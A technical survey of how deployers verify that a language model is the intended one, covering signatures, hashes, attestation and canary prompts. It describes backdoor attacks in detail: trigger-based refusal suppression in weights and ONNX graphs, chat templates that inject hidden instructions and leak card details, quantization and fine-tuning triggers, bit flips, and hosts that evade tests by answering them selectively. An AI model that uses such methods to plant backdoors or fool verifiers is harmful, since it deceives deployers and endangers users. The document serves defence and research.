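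Graphics processors (GPUs) can hash files faster because they work on many pieces of data at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that computes hashes on the GPU as part of loading a model. One of its methods builds a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of the data, then hashing those hashes in groups, and repeating this until a single hash covers everything. The GPU can hash different pieces at the same time. If one piece changes later, the program needs to recompute only that piece's hash and the hashes above it.

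Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry makes the time-critical phases of model authentication up to 269 times faster. The whole loading process is unlikely to speed up that much, because the weights of a model that runs on a GPU have to be copied there anyway. With that speedup, a three-minute calculation would take less than a second. Copying 100 GB of weights from main memory to the GPU would still take about three seconds at 32 GB per second, the speed Spoczynski and Melara give for a modern connection, and reading them from disk may take longer.

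### Altered weights in Qwen and duplicated weights in Pythia

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a signed manifest against a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-weight model released in August 2026. About 51 billion of these weights are in a lookup table that the model uses as it processes text. A much smaller group determines how the table's values influence the answer. In this group, the researchers changed six tensors (blocks of weights) containing 32.8 million weights in total, or 0.019% of the model.

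The change was enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers made two altered checkpoints and tested each on a different set of harmful requests. When the requests contained the trigger, the models gave harmful answers to 47.8% of one set and 64.0% of the other. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero. The researchers also gave one of the altered checkpoints 100 ordinary factual questions. It scored 84%, compared with 87% for the original, so routine testing could easily have missed the backdoor.

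The hash check detected the change without any knowledge of the trigger. The researchers' verifier accepted the original checkpoint, rejected the altered one and flagged exactly the six changed tensors. Keeping the edit small did not help the attacker. The standard Sigstore library would also have rejected the altered checkpoint, but it hashes files or large pieces of files, so it could not have identified the individual tensors.

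The rejection is unsurprising given how hashes work, but the attack also helps show which files the manifest should include. Models of this type can keep their lookup tables in separate files, and Fogel and colleagues argue that companies often guard such files less carefully than the main weights. The attack changed neither the table nor the main part of the model, so a verifier that checked only those would have missed it. The researchers recommend a manifest that covers every file and ties each table to the version of the model it belongs to.

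Hashes can reveal mistakes even without a signature or a trusted record. EleutherAI's Pythia models come with many snapshots from different points in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight snapshots of each of six models. Before the experiments, Xun's software hashed the weights of every snapshot and required all the hashes for a model to be different, since training should have changed the weights between snapshots.

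The model with 2.8 billion weights failed the test because, in a widely copied public version, files labelled as different snapshots had identical contents. A separate community report found that the early files were the same from the start of training to step 6,300. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so a researcher who skipped the hashing might have concluded that the model learned nothing during that period. Xun switched to a version with sound weights.

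There is no sign that anyone duplicated the weights on purpose. If the publisher had signed the duplicated files, checking the signature would not have revealed the error, because the files would have matched their manifest. Xun's check worked because it tested whether training had changed the weights, as it should have. A deployer can seldom run such a test on a single finished model.

### Who signs models

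NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can check the signatures themselves with the OpenSSF tool and NVIDIA's public certificate.

A deployer shouldn't rely on the badge alone, for two reasons. First, users check the catalogue's signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, and the deployer has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta. Second, NVIDIA has users download the certificate from the same online service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. It's safer to get the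 certificate once, confirm it through a different channel and keep it for later checks.

IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore and runs its own service for confirming the signer's identity. IBM describes the feature as experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reported in 2025 that Google was working on a prototype.

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, so it's hard to say what share of models these efforts cover. A deployer may well find that a model's publisher offers no signature. Sigstore has suggested that hubs could sign unsigned models when they receive them. The hub's signature would show that a file had not changed since its upload, but not who made it or what happened to it before then.

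A company deploying a model can do something similar without waiting for the hub. It might download an unsigned model, examine it, and sign the approved copy with its own key. Its servers could then refuse to load anything else. This protects the model from changes made after the examination, but any fault the examination missed would remain.

### When the signature is valid but the model is wrong

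A signature connects a publisher to a set of files, but the publisher may be dishonest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats each signature as a claim by the signer and leaves users to decide which signers to trust. A signed model can still contain a backdoor that the publisher planted or that an attacker added before signing. Fogel and colleagues say their verifier would not detect either kind of backdoor.

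An attacker who has stolen a signing key can alter a model and then sign it. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker might take over the publisher's account or the automated process that signs its releases. A verifier cannot distinguish that signature from a genuine one. The publisher may notice an unexpected entry in the public log, but some deployers could load the model before then.

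Old releases are another problem, because their signatures remain valid. Suppose the publisher of Heron-1B discovers that its chat template exposes private information and releases a corrected version. An attacker who controls a download site could keep offering the old version with its original signature, and every file would match the signed manifest. The log would show when the publisher signed the old version, but the deployer would still need to know that a newer one existed.

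To guard against this, the deployer should specify both the publisher and the exact release it has approved. Fogel and colleagues' manifest includes the approved model version. A deployer can get much the same protection by storing the approved manifest's hash in its own system and replacing that hash only after reviewing an update.

The original publisher's signature also can't be used to check a model that someone has converted. Many users run versions that a third party has compressed to fit on smaller machines. The third party can sign the compressed version, but the user then has to trust that party as well as the original publisher. Spoczynski and Melara point out that every such change, including further training, requires new hashes and a new signature.

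Signatures can also be forged if someone breaks the cryptography behind them. The keys described in Sigstore's documentation for version 1.1.1 use elliptic-curve cryptography with the standard curves P-256, P-384 and P-521. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public key and then sign anything in the publisher's name. The documentation lists no post-quantum signature method, meaning one designed to withstand such attacks.

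In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement doesn't show whether the findings affect model signatures.

The hashes could remain secure even if the signature method were broken. SHA-256 is a different kind of algorithm, and known quantum attacks weaken it far less than they weaken elliptic-curve signatures. If the hashes remained secure, publishers could keep their existing manifests and sign them again with a new method. A deployer that had stored the hash of an approved manifest on its own system could still recognise that release, even if an attacker could forge the publisher's signature.

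## When the model that runs differs from the files that were checked

A hash or signature describes a set of files at the moment someone checks them. Between that check and the model's first use, the deployer may convert the files to another format, compress the weights, train the model further, or load it onto a machine shared with other customers. Any of these steps can change how the model behaves. Some checks also cover only the weights, not the rest of the model.

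### Backdoors outside the weights

A program has to combine the weights with the user's input through a particular sequence of operations. Some file formats store this sequence, called the computation graph, with the weights. One is ONNX, which developers use to move models between different software and hardware. ONNX has no built-in way to detect changes to the graph.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes a backdoor added to the ONNX graphs of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The added operations look for a trigger phrase in the prompt and, if they find it, adjust the model's internal values to suppress its tendency to refuse harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Answers took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds, which no user would notice.

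The researchers did not retrain the models or change the original weights, so a hash check of only those weights would pass. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, including the order of its operations. A signed manifest of complete files already covers the graph if the publisher released the ONNX version.

Graph comparisons can raise false alarms, because programs that speed up ONNX models rewrite the models' graphs. Schulz and colleagues cite a test on more than 500 models in which one such program changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification models. A changed graph is therefore weak evidence of an attack but a good reason to test the model again.

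A hash of the weights also does not cover the chat template, which is a small program. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction before the operator's instructions.

One of these instructions was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger phrase present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the researchers asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model said a doctor instead of a priest. Without the phrase, the altered template produced exactly the same prompt as the original, so ordinary test questions could not have revealed the change. In another demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers'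 server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase as usual.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about a poisoned model that the researchers uploaded. Its template contained only text and ordinary conditions, which the scanners aren't designed to assess. The template was inside a GGUF file, which also holds the weights. A hash of the whole file would cover both, but volunteers make many GGUF files, so the original publisher has no hash for those.

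The verifier can instead extract the template and compare it with the one in the publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, but they warn that it would also flag templates that many companies customise for legitimate reasons. They consider these false alarms too frequent for large-scale use.

That may be too pessimistic. By their own count, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. Templates, unlike weights, are readable, so reviewers could read the most common ones and publish a list of approved hashes.

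### Models that turn harmful when compressed

The usual way to compress a model for a smaller machine is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Simple methods split the weights into blocks, divide each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and round the result to the nearest permitted level. When the model runs, the program multiplies each rounded value by the number used to divide it.

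In this invented example, a model adds up four weights. It writes secure code if the total is positive and insecure code if the total is negative. The permitted levels are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.80 | Nearest level | Weight after rounding | Originals that give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 (sets the scale) |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
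| −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.60 to −0.20 |
| −0.64 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.80 to −0.60 |
| **Total: 0.08** | | | **Total: −0.40** | |

The original model writes secure code and the quantized one doesn't. In an ordinary model, rounding errors mostly cancel out and do little harm, but an attacker can arrange for them to add up. This is possible because many different originals become the same quantized model, as the last column shows, so the attacker can look among them for one that behaves well.

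*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) first showed this with large language models. At full precision, the paper's altered version of the coding model StarCoder-3b wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests, compared with 70.5% for the untouched model, so a user might have preferred the altered one. After quantization to 8 bits, the altered model wrote secure code only 2.8% of the time, although its score on a general programming test was still close to the untouched model's.

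That attack relied on calculating the exact ranges in the last column. The popular "k-quant" methods for GGUF files make this infeasible, because they choose the scale by minimising the error over many weights together. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate ranges were good enough. They altered Llama 3.1 8B separately for five k-quant formats, with these results:

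| Behaviour | Untouched model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes secure code | 71.5% | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 21.7–29.3% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6–0.7% | 48.5–86.9% |

An attacker doesn't need to know which format a user will choose. A single model altered to target nine formats wrote secure code between 11% and 44% of the time after quantization. The attack transferred less well to GPTQ, a method that uses sample data to decide how to round. In a smaller model, the share of secure code still fell from 96% to 43% after GPTQ, but the model mentioned McDonald's, as the attack intended, in only 1.1% of answers.

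Tests at full precision would find nothing wrong with these models, and there may be no separate quantized file to inspect, because some programs quantize a model while loading it. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a model with 9 billion weights that ran from identical files at two precisions. When the text a tool returned to the model contained a trigger, the attack worked in all 30 trials at 4 bits and in none of 30 at 16 bits. The model's weight statistics also looked almost the same as a clean model's. *AGENTQ* recommends testing the model under every quantization setting in use and comparing the results with those at full precision.

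A deployer can also try to disrupt the attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization. This often works, but Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount differs between models, and too much makes the model worse. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) instead adds a small correction that restores part of the full-precision calculation. In Qwen2.5-3B, three attacks had produced quantized models that complied with 82–88% of harmful requests. The full correction reduced this to under 4%, and a lighter version that needs about 3.2% more memory reduced it to under 6%. The method requires the full-precision weights, so someone who has only a quantized file can't use it.

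### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Companies often fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, showed that this can also activate a backdoor. They trained their models to behave normally before fine-tuning. During that training, they also repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and rewarded bad behaviour that appeared afterwards. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's data or have to do anything after publishing the model.

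The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four ordinary public datasets. One version of Microsoft's Phi-2 that was meant to advertise McDonald's did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on code or medical questions also triggered the advertising. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers did not, probably because the model learned from it to answer without advertisements.

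Another experiment used Llama 3.2 3B. The altered model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before training on mathematics and 94.7% afterward. Some of that increase would have happened without the alteration, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The same training raised the clean model's compliance from 4.4% to 24.2%.

The attack's success varied with the user's training method, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to that choice. In a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, fine-tuning on medical questions led to advertisements in 43.6% of answers under the standard settings. The rate fell to 8.8% with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small addition to the model, and to 4.8% when the researchers trained all the weights at a fifth of the usual learning rate. They tested no model with more than 3 billion weights. Even so, if thousands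 of people download an attacker's model, only some of them need to use suitable settings for the attack to work.

The bad behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a deployer could detect it by testing the model during or after fine-tuning. The tests need to cover more than the new skill, because a hospital that checked only whether its model had become better at medical questions might never notice that the model now complied with harmful requests.

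### Bits that flip after loading

Even if the deployer checks the final version, its weights can change in memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. Rapidly rereading one row can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip some bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change data that belongs to another program.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced eight bit flips and used some of them against five image-recognition models. A single flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%.

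One flipped bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. In a 16-bit weight, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets the weight's magnitude. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. The error then spreads through the model's calculations. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

The files on disk stay intact, so hashing them again wouldn't reveal the problem. The GPU hashing in *Sentry* comes closer to checking the running model, and it works even when the weights reach the GPU without going through the main processor. But to detect a bit flip that happened an hour later, the program would have to hash the weights again.

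The attack required the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and error-correcting memory to be off. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. On the A6000, turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues considered this acceptable, and NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence.

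Error correction no longer looked sufficient a year later, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) presented a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* and tested it on four GPU models, including the A6000. With error correction off, they found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same group and two places where three did. Three flips can make the hardware "correct" the data wrongly without raising an alarm.

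When they turned on error correction for the A6000, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. After four days of preparation, the researchers could also take control of the host computer. They also tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs, and newer cards with the A6000's type of memory, and found no bit flips on either. The simplest way to protect a valuable model is to avoid sharing its GPU with strangers.

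### What remote attestation proves

A bank that rents a model from a hosting company can't inspect the company's machines. Remote attestation gives the bank some evidence about what those machines are running. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the host's operating system.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a common arrangement. When the protected system starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by hashing it. An Intel processor signs a report containing this measurement, and the NVIDIA GPU provides its own report. The bank checks that the signatures trace back to the two manufacturers' keys and compares the measurement with the value it expects. To rule out an old report, it can send a random number that the hardware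 must include in the signed data.

A measurement of the software doesn't necessarily identify the model, because the same serving program can load many different weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the protected software hashes the weights at startup, including those of a small added component, and the hardware signs the hash. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU and combining the hash with Intel's attestation. The bank could then confirm that its answers came from a system that had loaded the approved weights.

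The bank still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, their signing keys, and the software that does the hashing. In the *TEE.fail* experiments of 2025, academic researchers with physical access to a server read its memory traffic, extracted Intel attestation keys and forged reports. A hosting company has that kind of access to its own machines, so Spoczynski and Melara go too far in calling the combined evidence "unforgeable".

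If the software hashes the weights only at startup, later reports will repeat the same hash even if a bit has since flipped. NVIDIA's confidential computing gives one customer the whole GPU, which prevents the shared-GPU attack in *GPUHammer* but not every change after startup. People with administrator rights inside the protected system can also interfere with it. *EnclaveX* (2026) treats these administrators as a threat and adds a component that measures machine-learning applications while the system is running.

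*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and barely slows one with 70 billion.

### Checking the final version

A deployer should run its main checks on the version that will serve users, after all conversion and fine-tuning. It can first verify the publisher's signature on the original files, then convert or fine-tune the model on its own machines. Next it should test the result with the same chat template, precision and serving program that users will get. If the model passes, the deployer can sign a new manifest that covers the weights, graph and template. When quantization happens during loading, the manifest should also record the loading settings, because the files alone don't determine which model will run.

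Hashing each new version of a model takes little compute, but the tests have to be repeated for every version. A company that offers a model in three quantized formats and fine-tunes it every month would need 36 rounds of tests a year. It could save money by offering fewer formats. Downloading a ready-made quantized file saves the company from converting the model itself, but it has nothing to compare the file with unless it also has the original.

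## Test prompts with known answers, from sensitive samples to canaries

A published hash doesn't help when another company hosts the model, or when the deployer has just converted it to a new format. The verifier can still use canary prompts, comparing the newly loaded model's answers with those it recorded earlier from a trusted copy.

Encryption software has long checked itself in a similar way. The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, requires self-tests, and OpenSSL's *OSSL PROVIDER FIPS* describes how one widely used module runs them. The module computes a keyed hash of its own file and compares it with a value saved at installation. It also runs known-answer tests, in which an algorithm processes fixed data and must produce a stored result. Engineers can force any test to fail to confirm that the module reacts properly. A deployer could likewise load the wrong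 model once on purpose to see whether the canary check stops it.

An older version of the standard, described in Mozilla's *VE 09*, required a known-answer test of every cryptographic function at power-up and let operators repeat the tests on demand. Under the current version, most of these tests run just before each algorithm is first used, according to atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024).

Models are harder to test than encryption algorithms. A mistake in an encryption algorithm usually garbles nearly every output, so one example can reveal it. A model can be wrong about one subject and right about everything else. A canary prompt would probably have caught Mithril Security's PoisonGPT, for instance, only if it was about the first man on the moon.

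### How many prompts a check needs

Suppose tampering changes the answers to a share *s* of all the questions a verifier might ask, and the verifier picks *n* of them at random. Each prompt has a probability of 1 − *s* of missing the change, so the probability that at least one prompt reveals it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers changed | Prompts for a 95% chance of detection | Prompts for a 99% chance |
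|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 40% | 6 | 10 |

Passing a short test rules out very little. For example, an edited copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 agreed with the original on eight prompts. If an edit had changed 31% of a model's answers, the two versions would still agree on all of eight random prompts about 5% of the time.

If the prompts don't include a backdoor's trigger and the model otherwise answers as before, *s* is zero and no number of such prompts will detect the backdoor. The chat templates that Fogel and colleagues altered worked exactly this way.

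Training that plants a backdoor in a model's weights often also shifts the model's answers to unrelated questions, usually by too little to notice. A verifier can look for these side effects without knowing the trigger, and will find them sooner by choosing inputs on which small changes are likely to show.

### Choosing inputs that react to small changes

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) introduced this approach for image classifiers. In its setting, a customer uploads a classifier to a cloud service and afterwards sees only the labels it returns. The customer prepares a few "sensitive samples", images altered slightly so that the classifier's output depends as strongly as possible on its weights.

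The customer doesn't know which weights an attacker might change. But if the weights *W* change by a small amount Δ*w*, the output *f*(*W*, *x*) for an image *x* changes by roughly (∂*f*/∂*W*)·Δ*w*. The derivative ∂*f*/∂*W* lists how fast each output changes as each weight changes, so an image with large derivatives is likely to react to many different kinds of tampering. He and colleagues start from an ordinary image *v*₀ and search for

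*v* = argmaxₓ ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²_F, subject to ‖*x* − *v*₀‖ ≤ ε.

In words, *v* is the image with the largest sum of squared derivatives among those that differ from *v*₀ by at most ε. To save work, the researchers included only the weights in the classifier's last layer, which all the attacks they knew of had to change.

One image may not be enough, because it leaves some of the network's neurons (its basic computing units) inactive. Changing the weights that carry an inactive neuron's output does not affect the result for that image. The researchers therefore generated 100 sensitive samples and picked a few that together activated as many neurons as possible.

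In a face-recognition model with a backdoor, one sensitive sample revealed the change 94.1% of the time and two revealed it 99.8% of the time. Compression was harder to detect. When the researchers stored another classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, one sample detected the change 50.3% of the time, two detected it 84.7% of the time and ten almost always did. Two independent samples would have detected it only about 75% of the time, so choosing samples that complement each other seems to have helped.

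When a traffic-sign classifier was altered to misread stop signs, two ordinary images detected the change 10.6% of the time, while two sensitive samples almost always detected it. When a classifier returned its three most likely labels instead of one, a single sensitive sample was enough to detect the change in every attack for which the team reported this result.

Calculating the derivatives requires full access to the trusted model. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement so that customers and resellers can run the check too. Its program compresses an image into a short numerical code, alters the code and turns the altered code back into an image. It looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's label, then makes test images close to that point, where a slight change in the model can change the label.

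Five such images detected every backdoored or compressed classifier in the main experiments. Randomly chosen images detected the backdoored classifiers only 10–20% of the time. Under the default settings, making a test image took about 2 to 9 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. In the proposed service, an independent organisation holds a large supply of test images and issues fresh ones for each check, so that a dishonest host can't memorise the right answers.

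### Language models and random answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an intact model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapted sensitive samples and PublicCheck to language models by comparing the most likely first token. Both methods flagged intact models too often.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, allow for this randomness by recording the 50 most likely first tokens of the trusted model's answer to each test prompt. The check raises an alarm if the suspect model starts its answer with any other token. To find good prompts faster, they search for ones that produce large values in the model's second-to-last layer instead of calculating derivatives for all the weights. They show that, under some assumptions about the network, these values rise and fall with the derivatives. This shortcut reduced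 the time needed to make a prompt by about 70%.

The tests covered fine-tuning, planted backdoors and quantization in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. A single prompt did worst on Qwen-2.5-7B quantized to 8 bits, detecting the change 43.4% of the time. With five prompts, the detection rate was at least 99.2% for every model and every kind of change.

Hu and colleagues' method, RESF, looks at how often each first token appears over many repetitions. A good test prompt should get nearly the same first token every time from the intact model and noticeably different ones after tampering. The researchers therefore choose the prompt *x* that maximises

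*J*(*x*) = ‖∇_θ *H*(*x*; θ₀)‖ − λ*H*(*x*; θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the trusted model's weights and *H* is the entropy of the first token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The first term is large if a small change in the weights would alter the entropy quickly. The second term penalises prompts whose first token is already unpredictable, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The verifier sends each prompt up to 100 times. It raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears suspiciously early, or if the token frequencies don't fit the trusted model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. A host that only changes the temperature should therefore rarely cause an alarm.

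In the main experiments, RESF wrongly flagged intact models in at most 1.52% of tests with one prompt and 0.54% with five. The rate reached 2.12% when an intact model ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the 0.7 used for the recording. Preparing 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two data-centre GPUs, and the preparation must be repeated for each new version of the model.

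| Method | Tested on | Queries per test input | Detection with one input | Detection with five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerIDeep | Image classifiers | 1 | 50–98% | 99–100% |
| PublicCheck | Image classifiers | 1 | 59% on average for two image collections | 100% |
| ESF | Language models | 1 | 43–100% | 99–100% |
| RESF | Language models | Up to 100 | 32–93% | 96–100% |

The teams tested different models and attacks, so the table doesn't rank the methods. All four methods detect whether a model has changed, but not whether it has become dangerous. ESF, for example, detected harmless fine-tuning about as often as fine-tuning that planted a backdoor.

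ESF gave no false alarms in the team's tests as long as the model ran with no more randomness than the recorded sets allowed for. When there was more randomness, it wrongly flagged the intact model 11.2% of the time with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The drop is odd because ESF raises an alarm if any one of the five prompts fails, so five independent prompts with an error rate of 11.2% each would give a false alarm about 45% of the time. A deployer should measure the false alarm rate on its own system before relying on the check.

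### A host that answers the tests honestly

A dishonest host can keep the original model alongside the altered one, use the original to answer any test it recognises, and give everyone else the altered model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the quality that makes a test input useful also makes it recognisable.

For an input *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the probability that its label changes when someone modifies the model in a way drawn at random from a given set of modifications. Let Δ be the average of *s*(*x*) over the test inputs minus its average over ordinary inputs, so that Δ measures the tests' excess sensitivity. The theorem says that

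TV ≥ |Δ| and BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2.

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of input. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. BA is the best balanced accuracy any classifier can achieve in telling them apart, where balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tests and on ordinary inputs. Guessing gives 50%. The first inequality holds because *s*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and the averages of such a quantity over two distributions can't differ by more than the TV between them.

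Suppose one kind of tampering changes the answers to half of the test inputs but only a tenth of ordinary ones. The difference, Δ, is then 0.4, and some classifier can tell test inputs from ordinary ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 70%. A verifier can lower this minimum only by using less sensitive tests.

Hoque and colleagues examined sensitive samples, PublicCheck and three newer methods, IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry. They used three types of image classifier on three image collections and made 30 altered models for each of the nine combinations. The measured values of Δ guaranteed a balanced accuracy of only 53–71% in telling tests from ordinary images. When the researchers knew which method the verifier used, their own classifiers did far better, recognising 96–100% of the tests while wrongly flagging at most 4.8% of ordinary images on average.

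Sensitive samples had the smallest Δ of the five methods, yet the classifiers recognised 99.8% of them, so something besides excess sensitivity evidently makes the tests recognisable.

The next table shows the effect on the number of queries. Its last column gives how many images a verifier must send for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers from a host that answers selectively.

| Test images | Answers changed by tampering | Changed answers that the verifier still sees | Images needed |
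|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | At most 0.002% | At least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Ordinary images, the least sensitive tests, become the most efficient ones. The verifier does better if the host guesses the wrong method. In the best case for the verifier, the host had prepared for MiSentry but was tested with PublicCheck's images, and 66 of them were enough.

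The researchers also tried to design test images that were harder to recognise. A classifier built for the new method detected only 60% of them, partly because the program failed to alter about a quarter of the images. The labels of the successfully altered images changed 7.19% of the time, hardly more often than those of ordinary images, so the verifier would need 216 images instead of 221.

Hoque and colleagues did not test ESF or RESF, so we don't know how large the drawback of selective answering is for language models. But the theorem doesn't depend on the inputs being images, and Bai and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off. When they required ESF's prompts to stay closer to ordinary text, one prompt detected tampering 27.6% of the time and five did so 93.4% of the time, both below the lowest rates in their main results.

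A customer can easily ask 221 ordinary questions, but that number is based on an average of 7% of ordinary answers changing across the altered models. Those models included heavily compressed ones as well as backdoored ones. A well-made backdoor might change almost no ordinary answers, so ordinary questions would be unlikely to reveal it. Remote attestation, where the host supports it, gives the customer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

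### When the verifier runs the model

If the verifier runs the model on its own machine, no host can substitute another model's answers, so the verifier can use its most sensitive prompts, however strange they look.

An attacker who knows the canary prompts can train the altered model to answer them as the original would. Bai and colleagues simulated this by giving an attacker half of ESF's prompts. As the attacker's training progressed, the detection rate for a single leaked prompt fell to zero, while the prompts the attacker hadn't seen remained almost as effective. A deployer should therefore keep its canary prompts private and not rely on a list published with the model.

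Even secret test prompts may differ from real requests in some consistent way. For example, a verifier's prompts would probably not include the DEPLOYMENT marker that triggered the backdoor in Hubinger and colleagues' models. In principle, a backdoor could respond to any feature that separates real use from testing, such as a customer's name or a very long conversation. Taking canary prompts from the deployer's past traffic removes some of these differences, but it can't rule out a trigger that has never appeared in that traffic.

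Canary prompts are much better at catching accidents than deliberate tampering, because accidents aren't designed to evade them. A wrong file is usually the easiest accident to detect. When Bai and colleagues replaced one model with another, a single ESF prompt detected the change at least 66.6% of the time, and five prompts detected it at least 99.8% of the time. Replacements were hardest to detect when both models came from the same family, such as the larger and smaller versions of Qwen-2.5.

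These tests should also detect a bad conversion, but ESF is so sensitive that it flags properly quantized models as well as damaged ones. A deployer that quantizes its models should record canary answers from the quantized version after it passes its tests, and compare against them each time it loads the model.

A tokenizer that turns text into the wrong numbers will spoil nearly every answer, so almost any prompt can reveal it. But some tokenizer faults affect only accented letters, computer code or the special markers around a message, so the canary prompts should include all three and pass through the same chat template as real requests. A prompt that leads the model to call a tool could also reveal that the configuration lacks the right stop marker, an omission of the kind OpenAI corrected in gpt-oss-20b after its release.

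The verifier can also repeat the prompts while the model is in service, as FIPS 140 let operators repeat a cryptographic module's tests. This could reveal a fault that a hash of the files would miss, such as a harmful bit flip in memory.

### Why an intact model can fail an exact comparison

He and colleagues state that their method produces no false alarms, because an unchanged classifier always gives the same output for the same image. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different machines, even when it is set to always choose the most likely token.

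The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling.

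The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may differ greatly from the recorded one. Sensitive test inputs are especially prone to this, because an input that reacts to small changes in the weights may also react to small rounding errors.

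Comparing only the first token prevents one early difference from spoiling the whole comparison. A verifier that can see the model's probabilities can accept small deviations in them. It can also drop prompts on which the trusted model's answers differ across the machines in use, although this may remove some of the most sensitive prompts.

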